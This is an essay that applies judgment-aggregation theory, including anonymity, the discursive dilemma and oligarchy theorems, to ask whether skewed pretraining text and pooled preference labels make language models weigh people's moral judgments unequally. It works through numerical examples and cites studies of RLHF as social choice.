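# Does skewed training data make a language model weigh people's moral judgments unequally?

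## Anonymity and the idea of a model as an aggregator

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from text that people have written. If a user asks one whether it is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings, it will usually give a verdict. That verdict depends partly on what a very large number of people wrote, and those people disagreed with one another and wrote very unequal amounts. Some languages, cultures and individuals are heavily overrepresented in the training text. The question is whether all these people's judgments count equally in the verdict.

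According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers on the Delphi project trained a model to answer moral questions using 1.75 million human moral judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. Critics objected to this narrow range of people, particularly because the researchers presented Delphi as a possible future source of moral judgment, not only as a record of what the crowd workers thought.

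"Equally" could refer to sentences or to people. If a training process gave every sentence the same influence, a person who wrote ten thousand sentences would have ten thousand times the influence of a person who wrote one, and people who wrote nothing would have none. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists study questions of this sort in the theory of judgment aggregation, which deals with combining several people's yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions into one set of judgments.

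### Three people and two duties

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla judge two moral propositions. Proposition p is that adults have a duty to support their ageing parents, and q is that they have a duty to give to strangers in need. Ana, Ben and Carla also judge "p and q", the claim that adults have both duties.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
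| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person in the table has consistent views. Ben and Carla each reject one duty, so they are right to reject the conjunction. Yet if the three vote on each proposition separately, the group accepts p, accepts q, and denies that both hold, which is a contradiction. This happens because different people make up each majority. Ana and Ben accept p, Ana and Carla accept q, and only Ana accepts both.

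This is the discursive dilemma, which List and Pettit (2002) introduce with the same pattern of votes in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. The problem first drew attention in law, where in 1986 Kornhauser and Sager described a court of three judges who agree on what would make a defendant liable but disagree about the facts. List (2009) mentions a similar example from 1921 in *The theory of judgment aggregation*.

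A group that reasons from the premises most of its members accept can reach a conclusion that none of them holds. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise has a two-to-one majority, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. A language model that learned each premise from a different group of writers could likewise reach a conclusion that none of those writers holds.

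### Redistributing the judgments

Three definitions let us say what equal treatment would mean. A person's judgment set is the set of propositions they accept, so Ben's contains p, "not q" and "not both". A profile, (J₁, J₂, …, Jₙ), lists the judgment set of each of n people. An aggregation rule is a function F that takes a profile and returns the collective judgments, J = F(J₁, J₂, …, Jₙ). Majority voting on each proposition is one such rule.

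An aggregation rule satisfies anonymity if the result stays the same whenever the same judgments are redistributed among the people. As List and Pettit put it, the size of the majority behind a proposition may matter, but not which members it contains. In their 2014 textbook *Judgment Aggregation*, Grossi and Pigozzi say that an anonymous rule treats a profile as a multiset. The rule can use how many people hold each judgment set, but not who they are.

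We can use this definition to test a rule. If Ana gets Carla's judgments, Ben gets Ana's and Carla gets Ben's, the result under majority voting stays the same, because p still has two votes, q still has two, and "p and q" still has one. A dictatorship is a rule under which one fixed person's judgments are always the result. If Ana is the dictator, the group accepts both duties before the redistribution. Afterwards Ana holds the judgments Carla used to hold, so the group rejects the duty to parents. The group still contains the same three sets of judgments, so the result changed only because different people hold them.

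Anonymity requires that redistributing the same judgments among the people leave the result unchanged on every possible profile. A single redistribution that changes the result therefore shows that a rule is not anonymous. An unchanged result on one profile shows much less, because even Ana's dictatorship would have passed if all three people had agreed.

Dictatorship has one advantage in this example, because the group is consistent as long as Ana is. Majority voting treats the three people alike but returns a contradiction. More generally, List and Pettit proved that no rule that treats both people and propositions even-handedly can return complete and consistent judgments on every profile.

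### Pretraining and post-training

Making a language model takes two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, processes an enormous body of text. At each point, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the writer's actual continuation more probable. Nobody labels passages as true or decent during this process. After enough adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including sermons and insults.

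Post-training is later training on examples, preferences or rewards, and it shapes how the model answers. Developers increasingly seek improvements at this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific assessment of the same name. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, annotators see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second program that gives each answer y a score r(y). They usually assume that the share of annotators who prefer y to a rival y′ equals σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If 70 percent prefer y, its score is about 0.85 higher than that of y′. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

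Because of this penalty, the people who wrote the pretraining text can still affect the model's answers after it has been trained on annotators' preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the result for an idealised case: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e raised to the power βr(y), where r(y) is the answer's score and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 80 percent of the time and answer B 20 percent, and 70 percent of annotators prefer B. With β at 1, B rises only to about 37 percent. With β at 2, it reaches about 58 percent.

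### Post-training as social choice

Social choice theory studies how individual votes, preferences or judgments become collective decisions, and judgment aggregation is one of its branches. The theory applies to post-training because annotators disagree, and their judgments have to be combined into a single score for each answer. The standard method, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one correct answer. When the conflict is real, fitting the scores amounts to applying an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it. In the idealised case, the scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals it beats on average, and so tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones.

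*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise calls modern alignment pipelines preference aggregation systems "at their core". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained model optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

The best-known proposal for aggregating people's judgments deliberately comes from Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They want developers to decide openly who gives feedback, what those people judge, and how to combine their judgments. In a basic version of the current method, one annotator ranks the answers to a given prompt. In their first design, a jury ranks the answers, and developers combine the rankings by a stated rule before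 fitting a reward model. In their second, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, then combine its predictions for a set of characteristics that represents everyone the system affects. Both designs require someone to write down the aggregation rule, which other people can then examine.

Conitzer and colleagues are more cautious about anonymity itself. They explain it with the example of two voters who swap ballots, and they note that it rules out weighted voting as well as dictatorship. But they leave open whether developers should want it, since some annotators have more experience than others, and some may be influenced by others and so not give independent feedback.

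Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use "anonymous" in a different sense, to describe feedback that developers pool without regard to who gave it. Such pooling does not guarantee that people count equally. If one annotator supplies a thousand comparisons and another supplies ten, the first has a hundred times as many entries in the pool, with or without names attached.

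This work also fits moral questions only loosely, because most of it concerns preferences. Grossi and Pigozzi relay an argument by Kornhauser and Sager that preferences differ from judgments. Two people can want different things without either being mistaken, but if they disagree about whether something is true, each has to think that somebody is wrong. A moral verdict looks more like a judgment (though philosophers dispute that), which is one reason to start from judgment aggregation rather than the theory of voting on candidates.

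### Pretraining as an analogy

Conitzer and colleagues end by suggesting that social choice could also help determine the data on which developers train AI systems. But pretraining is very different from post-training, where annotators compare answers and know that they are giving feedback. The people who wrote the pretraining text were mostly writing for some other purpose and cast no votes. Describing pretraining as judgment aggregation therefore relies on an analogy that still needs testing. It treats their texts as the profile, the training procedure as the aggregation rule, and the model's answers as the collective judgments.

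Some earlier work makes the idea of a model as an aggregator at least plausible. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) assumes that pretraining text consists of statements by many agents, each with its own beliefs and style. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a small neural network was trained on 10,000 short, generated documents from an "incoherent encyclopedia", whose two types of author hold conflicting beliefs. Samples from a model trained this way can contradict one another, and as a whole they match neither type of author's beliefs nor any other coherent set.

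That only partly resembles the bottom row of the table above. In the encyclopedia, the contradictions arise because different samples follow different authors, and no majority forms on anything. The trained network's internal state also carried information about the author's identity. The network had learned to imitate each author in turn more than it had merged them into one point of view.

Another mismatch is that an aggregation rule returns one set of yes-or-no judgments, while a language model returns probabilities, and its answer can change with the wording of the prompt. We can narrow this gap by looking only at the model's default answer, meaning what it says when nobody has told it to speak for any particular group. The permutation test then makes sense, at least as a thought experiment. We would keep the amount each person writes fixed, swap the opinions of the people who write most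 with those of the people who write least, and retrain the model. If its default answer to the moral question changes, the process is not anonymous with respect to people, even if it gave every sentence the same influence.

This raises three questions. Does skewed training text violate anonymity in this sense? If it does, is the model an oligarchy, meaning a rule that accepts exactly what every member of some fixed group accepts, or a less extreme rule? And can developers correct this by reweighting, that is, by changing how much each text or person counts in training? The questions need separate answers because a rule can give some people more weight than others without excluding anyone.

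## How unequal amounts of text become unequal weight

The simplest case is a model that has only been pretrained and fits its training text perfectly. Skewed text makes such a model violate anonymity, and elementary probability is enough to show why.

### The prediction as an average over writers

Let x be a prompt that raises a moral question, and suppose that a fraction q of the passages that follow x in the training text approve of the act in question. If the model gives approval a probability of m, its average prediction error on these passages is

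−q log m − (1 − q) log(1 − m).

This standard measure of error is large when the model gives a low probability to what the writer actually wrote. Setting its derivative to zero gives m = q, so the model with the smallest error returns the fraction found in the text, regardless of who wrote the passages.

Now divide the writers into groups in any way you like. Let P(g | x) be the probability that a passage containing x comes from group g, and let p_g(y | x) be the probability that a writer in group g continues with y. The laws of probability then give

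p(y | x) = Σ_g P(g | x) p_g(y | x).

The model's answer is a weighted average of what each group would write, and P(g | x) is the weight of group g. Bayes' rule shows where the weights come from:

P(g | x) = s_g p_g(x) / Σ_h s_h p_h(x).

Here s_g is the group's text share, the fraction of the training text that it wrote, and p_g(x) is the probability of the prompt x in that group's writing. A group has more weight if it wrote more of the text, and also if the prompt is typical of its writing.

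*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses equations of this form to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In this setting, each document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, which the model has to infer to predict the text. Like the derivation above, the paper assumes that the model fits the training text exactly. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text with this structure. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and the hidden concepts were crucial to that ability.

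The hidden variable can also be the writer. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorise, describes a model's output as a weighted sum of writing styles, one for each author or demographic group. The "incoherent encyclopedia", with its two conflicting types of author, also fits this description.

### Three groups and one act

Suppose 100 people, divided into three groups, disagree about whether some act is permissible. Within each group, everyone writes the same amount.

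| Group | Population share | Text share | Members who approve | Text share per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 80% | 3.5% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 40% | 0.83% |
| C | 50% | 5% | 20% | 0.1% |

Assume for now that people write what they think and that the prompt is equally typical of all three groups, so that the weights equal the text shares. The model then approves with probability

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.67.

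If each person had equal weight, the figure would be

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.38.

So most people reject the act, but the model gives an approving answer about two times in three. Its usual answer differs from the majority's because each member of A has 35 times the weight of each member of C. Sharpening is any training or sampling step that makes a model give its most probable answer more often than that answer appears in the data. If the developers also used it, the approval rate would rise above 0.67.

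Training longer or fitting the text better would not help. On this text, a model that returned 0.38 would have an average error of about 0.81 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.63 for a model that returned 0.67. Pretraining reduces prediction error, so it would move the model's answer from 0.38 towards 0.67.

### How the prompt shifts the weights

A prompt is usually more typical of some people's writing than of others'. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simplified example in which the training text mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. The model has to infer from the context which of the two it is continuing, and a few Reddit-style sentences could be enough to push it into what they call a "Reddit mode".

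The same thing can happen to groups of people. Suppose each sentence of a prompt is twice as probable in C's writing as in A's or B's, and the sentences count as independent evidence. C's weight then starts at its share of the text and doubles with each sentence, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

| Sentences typical of C | Weight of C | Model's approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
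| 3 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.21 |

Four such sentences reverse the verdict, and after ten the model answers almost exactly as C would. The weights a model gives to people's judgments therefore depend on the prompt. Shares of the training text matter most when the prompt contains little evidence about who is likely to be writing, which is roughly the case for a default answer. Even then, the language of the prompt is evidence about the writer.

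Moral verdicts shift with language in real models. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) describe wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model that condemned the parents in English supported them when it read the same story in Chinese. The researchers tested nine models, separately varying the language of the story and the language of the model's written reasoning. On 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, changing the reasoning language moved the share of guilty verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the story language. The results on 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese collection were almost the same.

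That would be expected if language changed the weights, but other explanations are possible. To get Chinese reasoning, the researchers used instructions such as telling the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which is itself strong evidence about the supposed writer. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning tended to go with more lenient verdicts. The considerations that made a verdict harsher or milder kept nearly the same order of importance in both languages, so the severity of the verdicts seems to have changed more than the priorities behind them. That fits a shift in weight between groups that differ mainly in severity, whereas a shift between groups with opposed moral priorities would probably have changed the order. Li and colleagues tested only one pair of languages, so they do not know whether other languages would produce the same leniency.

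A second study, *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), compares moral ratings in nine languages. The ratings differed most between languages when a scenario hinted at the institutions involved but left their character unclear. When the scenario spelled out the same information, the differences shrank to the level found in scenarios with no institutional content. One possible explanation is that the weights matter only when the groups would write different things. If p_A, p_B and p_C are equal for a prompt, every set of weights gives the same average. When a scenario is ambiguous, writers may fill in the gaps from their own experience, so the average depends on whose experience has more weight. However, the ratings did not exactly follow institutional quality. Ratings in Hindi were the most permissive, although Hindi did not have the lowest score for institutional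 quality.

### Anonymous over texts but not over people

The three-group example fails the permutation test. Of the 100 people, 38 approve of the act: 16 in A, 12 in B and 10 in C. Now let the 16 approvers in A exchange opinions with 16 people in C who disapprove, while everyone goes on writing as much as before. There are still 38 approvals and 62 rejections. But nobody in A approves any more, and 26 of the 50 people in C do. The model's approval rate becomes

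0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.126.

The model's approval rate falls from 67 percent to about 13 percent, though the only change is in who holds which opinion. With the same number of approvers, the rate would be about 4 percent if all 38 belonged to C, and 85 percent if they were the 20 members of A and 18 members of B. An anonymous rule would give the same result in all these cases.

Training does not use information about who wrote a text, so it does not favor members of A as such. If two passages of equal length and equal relevance to the prompt exchanged their verdicts, the prediction would stay the same. The rule is therefore anonymous over texts, but it is anonymous over people only if everyone writes the same amount of relevant text. Otherwise, a prolific writer has more weight, as if they had several votes. If person i wrote a fraction t_i of the text, their weight on prompt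 x is proportional to t_i p_i(x), the same formula as for groups.

Social choice theorists have studied a similar problem in online voting. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting several times under different accounts, and Conitzer and colleagues list this among the properties that could matter for AI. In pretraining text, a writer can be counted many times under one name. A thousand signed posts count as a thousand passages, and so do a thousand copies of one post unless the developers remove duplicates.

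### Writing little and writing nothing

Although each member of C has very little weight, C can still decide the outcome. If A and B were both evenly split, they would together contribute 0.475 to the model's approval rate. The total would be 0.485 if 20 percent of C approved and 0.515 if 80 percent did, so C's opinion would determine which answer was more probable. C's small weight would matter little if the other groups leaned clearly one way.

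People who wrote nothing have zero weight, however the others divide. Suppose 20 of the 50 people in C never write, and the other 30 produce all of C's text, which is 5 percent of the total. Six of these 30 approve, so 20 percent of C's text still expresses approval. The true approval rate in the population is 54 percent if all 20 silent people approve and 34 percent if none of them do. The training text, and therefore the model, is the same in both cases.

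Giving C more weight would not solve this. Even if C's text counted for 50 percent, matching its share of the population, the result would be 0.38 in both cases, because the extra weight would go to the opinions of the 30 people who wrote. A developer can in principle correct low weight by multiplication, but that cannot supply opinions missing from the text. Treating C's writers as stand-ins for its silent members may be reasonable, but it assumes that the two groups think alike, and people who write a lot about a moral question may well differ from those who never mention it.

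Small children and non-human animals can't write training text. Conitzer and colleagues note that AI systems may affect them even though they can't give feedback, and suggest that dedicated representatives might have to speak for them. Other people write about them in pretraining text, but nobody has chosen those writers to represent them.

### Preference training as a random draw

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved a related result for post-training, where people do judge a model's answers. In their framework, each query z offers two answers. A list of numbers, α_z, describes how the answers differ, for instance in length or caution, and another list, θ_n, describes how much person n cares about each feature. The product α_z·θ_n measures how much more the person likes the first answer than the second. The person chooses the first answer with probability σ(α_z·θ_n), where σ is the S-shaped function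 used in reward modelling. The model has its own list, θ, and chooses in the same way.

Training on pooled labels finds the θ that best predicts all the choices, regardless of who made them. At the best fit, the answers the model picks have the same average features as the answers the labellers picked. Each person's welfare is their average gain over a model that tosses a coin, and under these assumptions it depends only on those average features. Each person's expected welfare under the trained model is therefore the same as under a simpler procedure that, for each query, draws one of its labellers at random, in proportion to the number of labels they supplied, and answers as that labeller would.

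If members of A supply 70 percent of the labels on every query, the draw picks one of them 70 percent of the time. Recruiting labellers and dividing the work among them already fixes these weights, so nobody has to choose them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard method implicitly applies the Borda count, which also averages over the labels in the pool.

When labellers always choose the answer they prefer, and each labeller's share of the labels is the same on every query, economists would call the procedure a random dictatorship. A lottery picks the person whose preference decides the outcome, and it can give everyone an equal chance.

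In this kind of lottery, no labeller can gain by misreporting which answer they prefer. This no longer holds when labellers are less consistent. Someone who would really choose an answer 70 percent of the time can then pull the model further in their direction by choosing it every time. Influence therefore depends on how decisively people answer as well as on how many labels they supply.

The post-training result closely resembles the formula for pretraining, because sampling an answer from the mixture is like picking a writer at random, with probability proportional to how much relevant text they wrote, and continuing as that writer would. But the post-training result is weaker in one respect, because it shows only that the model and the lottery give people the same welfare on average over all queries. They may still answer particular queries differently.

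The proof also assumes that people's preferences are linear in a fixed set of features and that the queries in training have the same distribution as the queries in use. If the features leave out something people care about, or if users ask different kinds of questions, the equivalence holds only approximately or not at all. For example, the theorem does not cover a model trained mostly on coding questions and then asked about family duties.

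Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their framework to data on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. Pooled training left some of them worse off than a coin toss would have. So did a random dictatorship that gave every annotator the same chance of deciding, so equal weight does not guarantee that everyone benefits. A developer can instead set a minimum level of welfare, which amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the chatbot data, this kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose.

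### Which models reweighting can reach

The same paper examines which models a developer could produce by changing the weights on the labels. Suppose that three labellers would choose a given answer 80, 40 and 20 percent of the time. A developer who can set the weights freely can aim for any figure between 20 and 80 percent. If each labeller has a weight of one third, the target has to be the average, about 47 percent.

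In general, too, if the developer can set weights person by person and query by query, training can reach any model whose preference on each query lies between those of the most extreme labellers. This includes every weighted average of the labellers' preferences. If each of the N people must have a weight of 1/N on every query, training can reach at most one model, apart from differences that never affect its choices. There may be none, because a single list θ cannot always reproduce the average choice on every query.

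Weighting labels equally is also different from weighting preferences equally. Suppose one labeller prefers answer y to the alternative by 4 units, while two others prefer the alternative by 1.5 units each. The average preference is (4 − 1.5 − 1.5)/3, or about 0.33 in favour of y, and a model with that preference would choose y 58 percent of the time. But the three labellers would choose y 98, 18 and 18 percent of the time, which averages 45 percent. Because a probability cannot exceed one, the first labeller's strong preference has only a limited effect on the pooled labels. To reach 58 percent, the developer would have to give the first labeller about half the total weight instead of a third.

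Giving extra weight to strong preferences need not violate anonymity. If people exchanged views, the extra weight would move with the strong preference and the result would stay the same, so the rule would pass the permutation test. A rule violates anonymity when weight stays with a particular person whatever that person thinks, as it does when someone gets more weight for having written more.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use "anonymous" both for pooling without names and for giving each person a weight of exactly 1/N. Pooled training meets the second, stricter condition only if everyone supplies the same share of the labels on every query.

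### Why equal weight requires names

A developer cannot correct the weights from the pooled text alone. In the three-group example, a developer who looked at 1,000 equally relevant passages would find about 670 that approve of the act. The count would be the same if 67 percent of each group approved. Weighting each person equally would then give 0.67, but in the original example it gives 0.38. To tell the two situations apart, the developer has to know which group wrote each passage and how many people are in each group.

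Group labels are still not enough if members of a group write unequal amounts. Suppose one member wrote half of C's text. Half of any weight added to C would then go to that person. To treat C's members equally, the developer must also identify which passages have the same author.

A similar difficulty arises with preference data. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where annotators disagree. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that these models cannot connect the same annotator's responses across questions. If 40 percent of annotators dissent on each of ten questions, they may be the same people every time, which would make them a permanent minority, or a different group on each question, so that everyone sometimes loses. The range of scores for each answer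 could look the same in both cases.

The design by Conitzer and colleagues that predicts ratings from a person's characteristics also needs information about who said what. Without it, the design reduces to the ordinary pooled model, which is vulnerable when some evaluators are overrepresented. A labelling company can record who supplied each label, but for web text the author's name, language community or country is often missing or unreliable.

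### The objection that text is not a ballot

Text about morality does not always express its author's view. A novelist may give a cruel character a persuasive speech, a scholar may quote an opinion in order to refute it, and a student may defend an assigned side in a debate. So p_g(y | x), the rate at which a group's text expresses approval, can differ from the rate at which its members approve. Suppose a quarter of A's passages about the act report an opponent's rejection of it, and the rest express the writers' own views. The approval rate in A's text then falls from 80 to 60 percent, and the model's figure falls from 0.67 to 0.53.

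Context removes part of this problem. A sincere question to an adviser resembles passages in which people answer in their own voice more than it resembles a villain's monologue, so a model that predicts well will rely more on those passages. But the separation is incomplete. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when researchers further trained language models on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits could transfer to the assistant, even though the stories were not direct evidence of what the assistant was like. A text can therefore influence a model's behaviour even if it doesn't express the author's own judgment.

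The objection also has a moral side. A ballot gives the voter a say that others have reason to respect, and it is hard to see how a forum post could do that. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgments to new cases, providing evidence about some question, and exercising authority over what the system does. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population, and probably only if the designers also consent to the arrangement. Neither condition holds for the writers of pretraining text.

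People's moral judgments can still provide evidence, and their fair weight depends on what the evidence is about. If it concerns whether something is true, knowledgeable people may deserve more weight. If it concerns what a community believes, Coyne says that annotators must either be good judges of those beliefs or form a representative pool. By that standard, the text in the three-group example is a poor sample of the population's opinions, even if nobody has a right to a vote.

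Post-training is another reason that writers' shares of the training text may not match their weight in a model's moral judgments. *Story Imprinting* attributes to Marks and colleagues (2026) the view that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people and characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a version in which post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers, so its values come from those fragments. If that is right, many writers' judgments still influence the model's default answer, but we can't tell how much weight each writer has from their share of the text alone.

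Two findings support that caution. Twelve of the 13 models that Li and colleagues tested were more lenient than the Reddit community whose dilemmas they judged. On average, the models found the poster at fault in 39.6 percent of cases, against 53.6 percent for the community. The gap shows that a model's verdicts can be far from those of people who wrote at length about the same cases, but it does not measure the effect of post-training, because that forum is only one source of training text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compares models' rankings of news sources with document counts in ten widely used pretraining corpora. Several sources with high counts ranked low. This may be because a source's standing depends on what others write about it as well as on how often it appears.

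The permutation test does not depend on the analogy with voting, which breaks down in several places. A model can fail the test only if people's opinions affect what they write and what they write affects the answer. Quotation and fiction weaken the first effect, and post-training weakens the second, but they reduce a prolific writer's advantage without removing it. Suppose the developers' rules decided half of the model's answers in the three-group example, and the text decided the rest. The redistribution that lowered approval from 67 percent to 13 percent would then lower it by 27 percentage points instead of 54, and the model would still fail the test.

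## When unequal weight becomes oligarchy

In judgment aggregation the word "oligarchy" has an exact meaning, narrower than the everyday sense of rule by a few. Let M be a fixed, non-empty group of people. A rule is an oligarchy if, on every profile, it accepts exactly the propositions that all members of M accept:

F(J₁, J₂, …, Jₙ) = ⋂ Jᵢ, taken over every i in M.

Ana accepts both duties, Ben accepts only the duty to parents, and Carla accepts only the duty to strangers. If M contains Ana and Ben, the group accepts the duty to parents. It has no view on the duty to strangers or on whether adults have both duties, because Ana and Ben disagree about these. Carla's opinions make no difference. If M contains Ben and Carla, the group accepts only that adults don't have both duties. If M contains only Ana, the rule is a dictatorship. If M contains all three, the group has no view on any of these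 propositions, because the three don't all agree on any of them.

An oligarchy is therefore harsher on outsiders than most weighted rules, because they have no influence, and more equal among insiders, because each has a veto. It also leaves many questions open. Dietrich and List (2006) use this definition in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*. Dietrich and Mongin (2007) also adopt it in *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, but point out that other writers use the word "oligarchy" differently.

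### The oligarchy theorem

Many impossibility results in this field assume that the group must reach a verdict on every proposition. Dietrich and List asked which rules become available if the group may stay silent on some. They proved that oligarchies are the only rules that meet four conditions, provided that the propositions are closely enough connected. The conditions are:

- Universal domain: the rule returns a result for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets.
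- Deductive closure: if the propositions it accepts entail another one under consideration, it accepts that one as well.
- Respect for unanimity: if everyone has the same judgment set, the rule returns that set.
- Independence: whether the rule accepts a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, whatever they think about anything else.

The agenda is the set of propositions under consideration. One proposition conditionally entails another if it does so together with other propositions on the agenda that are compatible with the first proposition and with the denial of the second. The theorem requires that a chain of conditional entailments lead from any proposition on the agenda to any other, except those that are true or false by logic alone. It also requires the agenda to include a set of propositions that contradict one another only when taken all together, and that become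 consistent if we negate some even number of them. "Adults have a duty to their parents", "adults have a duty to strangers" and "adults do not have both duties" form such a set, because negating the first two removes the contradiction.

Dietrich and List show that rankings of three or more options meet both requirements. They rank options by preference, but a ranking of lying, stealing and promise-breaking from most to least wrong has the same logical structure. If lying is worse than stealing, and stealing is worse than breaking a promise, then lying is worse than breaking a promise.

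The agenda of Ana, Ben and Carla does not meet the first requirement, because no chain leads from rejecting a duty to accepting one. For this agenda, a non-oligarchic rule can satisfy all four conditions. It accepts a duty, or the claim that adults have both duties, if everyone accepts it, and otherwise rejects it. The rule is anonymous and consistent, and it either accepts or rejects every proposition. However, accepting a duty requires unanimity, whereas one dissenter is enough to reject it. If we strengthen independence to systematicity, which requires the same standard for every proposition, another of Dietrich and List's theorems applies, and only oligarchies satisfy the conditions.

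*A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences* (Gärdenfors, 2006) gives an earlier proof that makes it easier to see how the oligarchs arise. A group is decisive if the rule accepts whatever all its members accept. Suppose that Ana and Ben together are decisive, that Ana and Carla together are decisive, and that only Ana accepts some proposition x. Now suppose that people's opinions on an unrelated proposition y change so that Ben accepts y and Carla rejects it.

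The rule accepts "x or y" because Ana and Ben both accept it, and "x or not y" because Ana and Carla both accept it. Together these propositions entail x, so by deductive closure the rule accepts x. Nobody's opinion about x has changed, so by independence the rule must have accepted x at the start. Ana is therefore decisive alone. The same argument works for any two decisive groups, and repeating it in a finite population leads to a smallest decisive group.

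In Gärdenfors's weaker result, the rule accepts everything the smallest decisive group agrees on, but may also accept other propositions. The result also requires an infinite agenda, in which every proposition has another that is logically unrelated to it. Dietrich and List showed, without requiring an infinite agenda, that the rule accepts only what the oligarchs agree on.

If the rule must also reach a verdict on every proposition, it has to be a dictatorship. If it must instead be anonymous, it has to be the unanimity rule, where M contains everyone. In *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) derive the unanimity rule from the requirement that each perspective makes a difference to the result on at least one profile, which looks much milder than anonymity. Applied to moral theories, their version accepts that we must not torture babies, provided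 that no admissible theory disagrees. It gives no verdict on many trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by killing one, because theories that judge acts by their consequences conflict there with theories based on duties.

With millions of people, the unanimity rule would produce almost no judgments. So if a language model satisfied all the conditions and still produced judgments on disputed moral questions, those judgments would have to come from an oligarchy of only some of the people.

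### Whether a language model meets the conditions

Universal domain and respect for unanimity are the easiest conditions to accept. A real model has only one body of training text, but we can imagine retraining it on any other. If all writers would give the same answer to a prompt, the weighted average of their answers is that answer, though post-training could still override it.

Deductive closure is a much bigger problem. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla write equal amounts and a pretrained model fits their text perfectly. It affirms each duty two-thirds of the time, but affirms that adults have both duties only one-third of the time. If we take its more frequent answer as its judgment, it accepts each duty but denies that adults have both, which is the discursive dilemma again.

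We could require a higher probability, say 90 percent, before accepting a proposition. But if ten independent propositions each have a probability of 95 percent, the probability that all ten are true is only about 60 percent, so we would accept each one but not their conjunction. Dietrich and List (2018) generalize this difficulty in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*. They prove that no method of turning probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs satisfies four initially plausible requirements, except in limiting cases. They derive this from the judgment-aggregation version of Arrow's impossibility theorem in social choice theory.

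A threshold of 100 percent does guarantee deductive closure, though nobody uses language models this way. The perfectly fitted model then accepts a proposition only if every writer with any weight on that prompt would affirm it. This makes it an exact oligarchy that includes everyone who wrote something relevant and excludes everyone else. But the members' shares of the text no longer matter, because one dissenting writer can block a proposition as effectively as a million can.

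Independence fails as well, because a model doesn't learn each moral question separately. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) notes that a scoring model trained on people's judgments, unlike a direct majority vote, shares parameters across items and carries over information from pretraining. If people changed only what they wrote about eating pigs, the model's verdict on eating dogs might change too.

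Training on preferences can break independence in another way. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green, while two rank red first, then green, then blue. With only red and blue on offer, blue wins by three votes to two. The standard method behaves like the Borda count, so adding green puts red ahead of blue by 7 points to 6, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two colours.

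Independence could be required only for basic claims, since a careful reasoner derives the rest. Dietrich and Mongin study rules of this type, which aggregate judgments on chosen premises one by one and may treat other propositions differently. If the propositions have suitable logical connections and the rule respects unanimity on the whole agenda, it is still an oligarchy on the premises. This narrower requirement doesn't fit a language model either, because shared parameters connect its answers about premises just as they connect its other answers.

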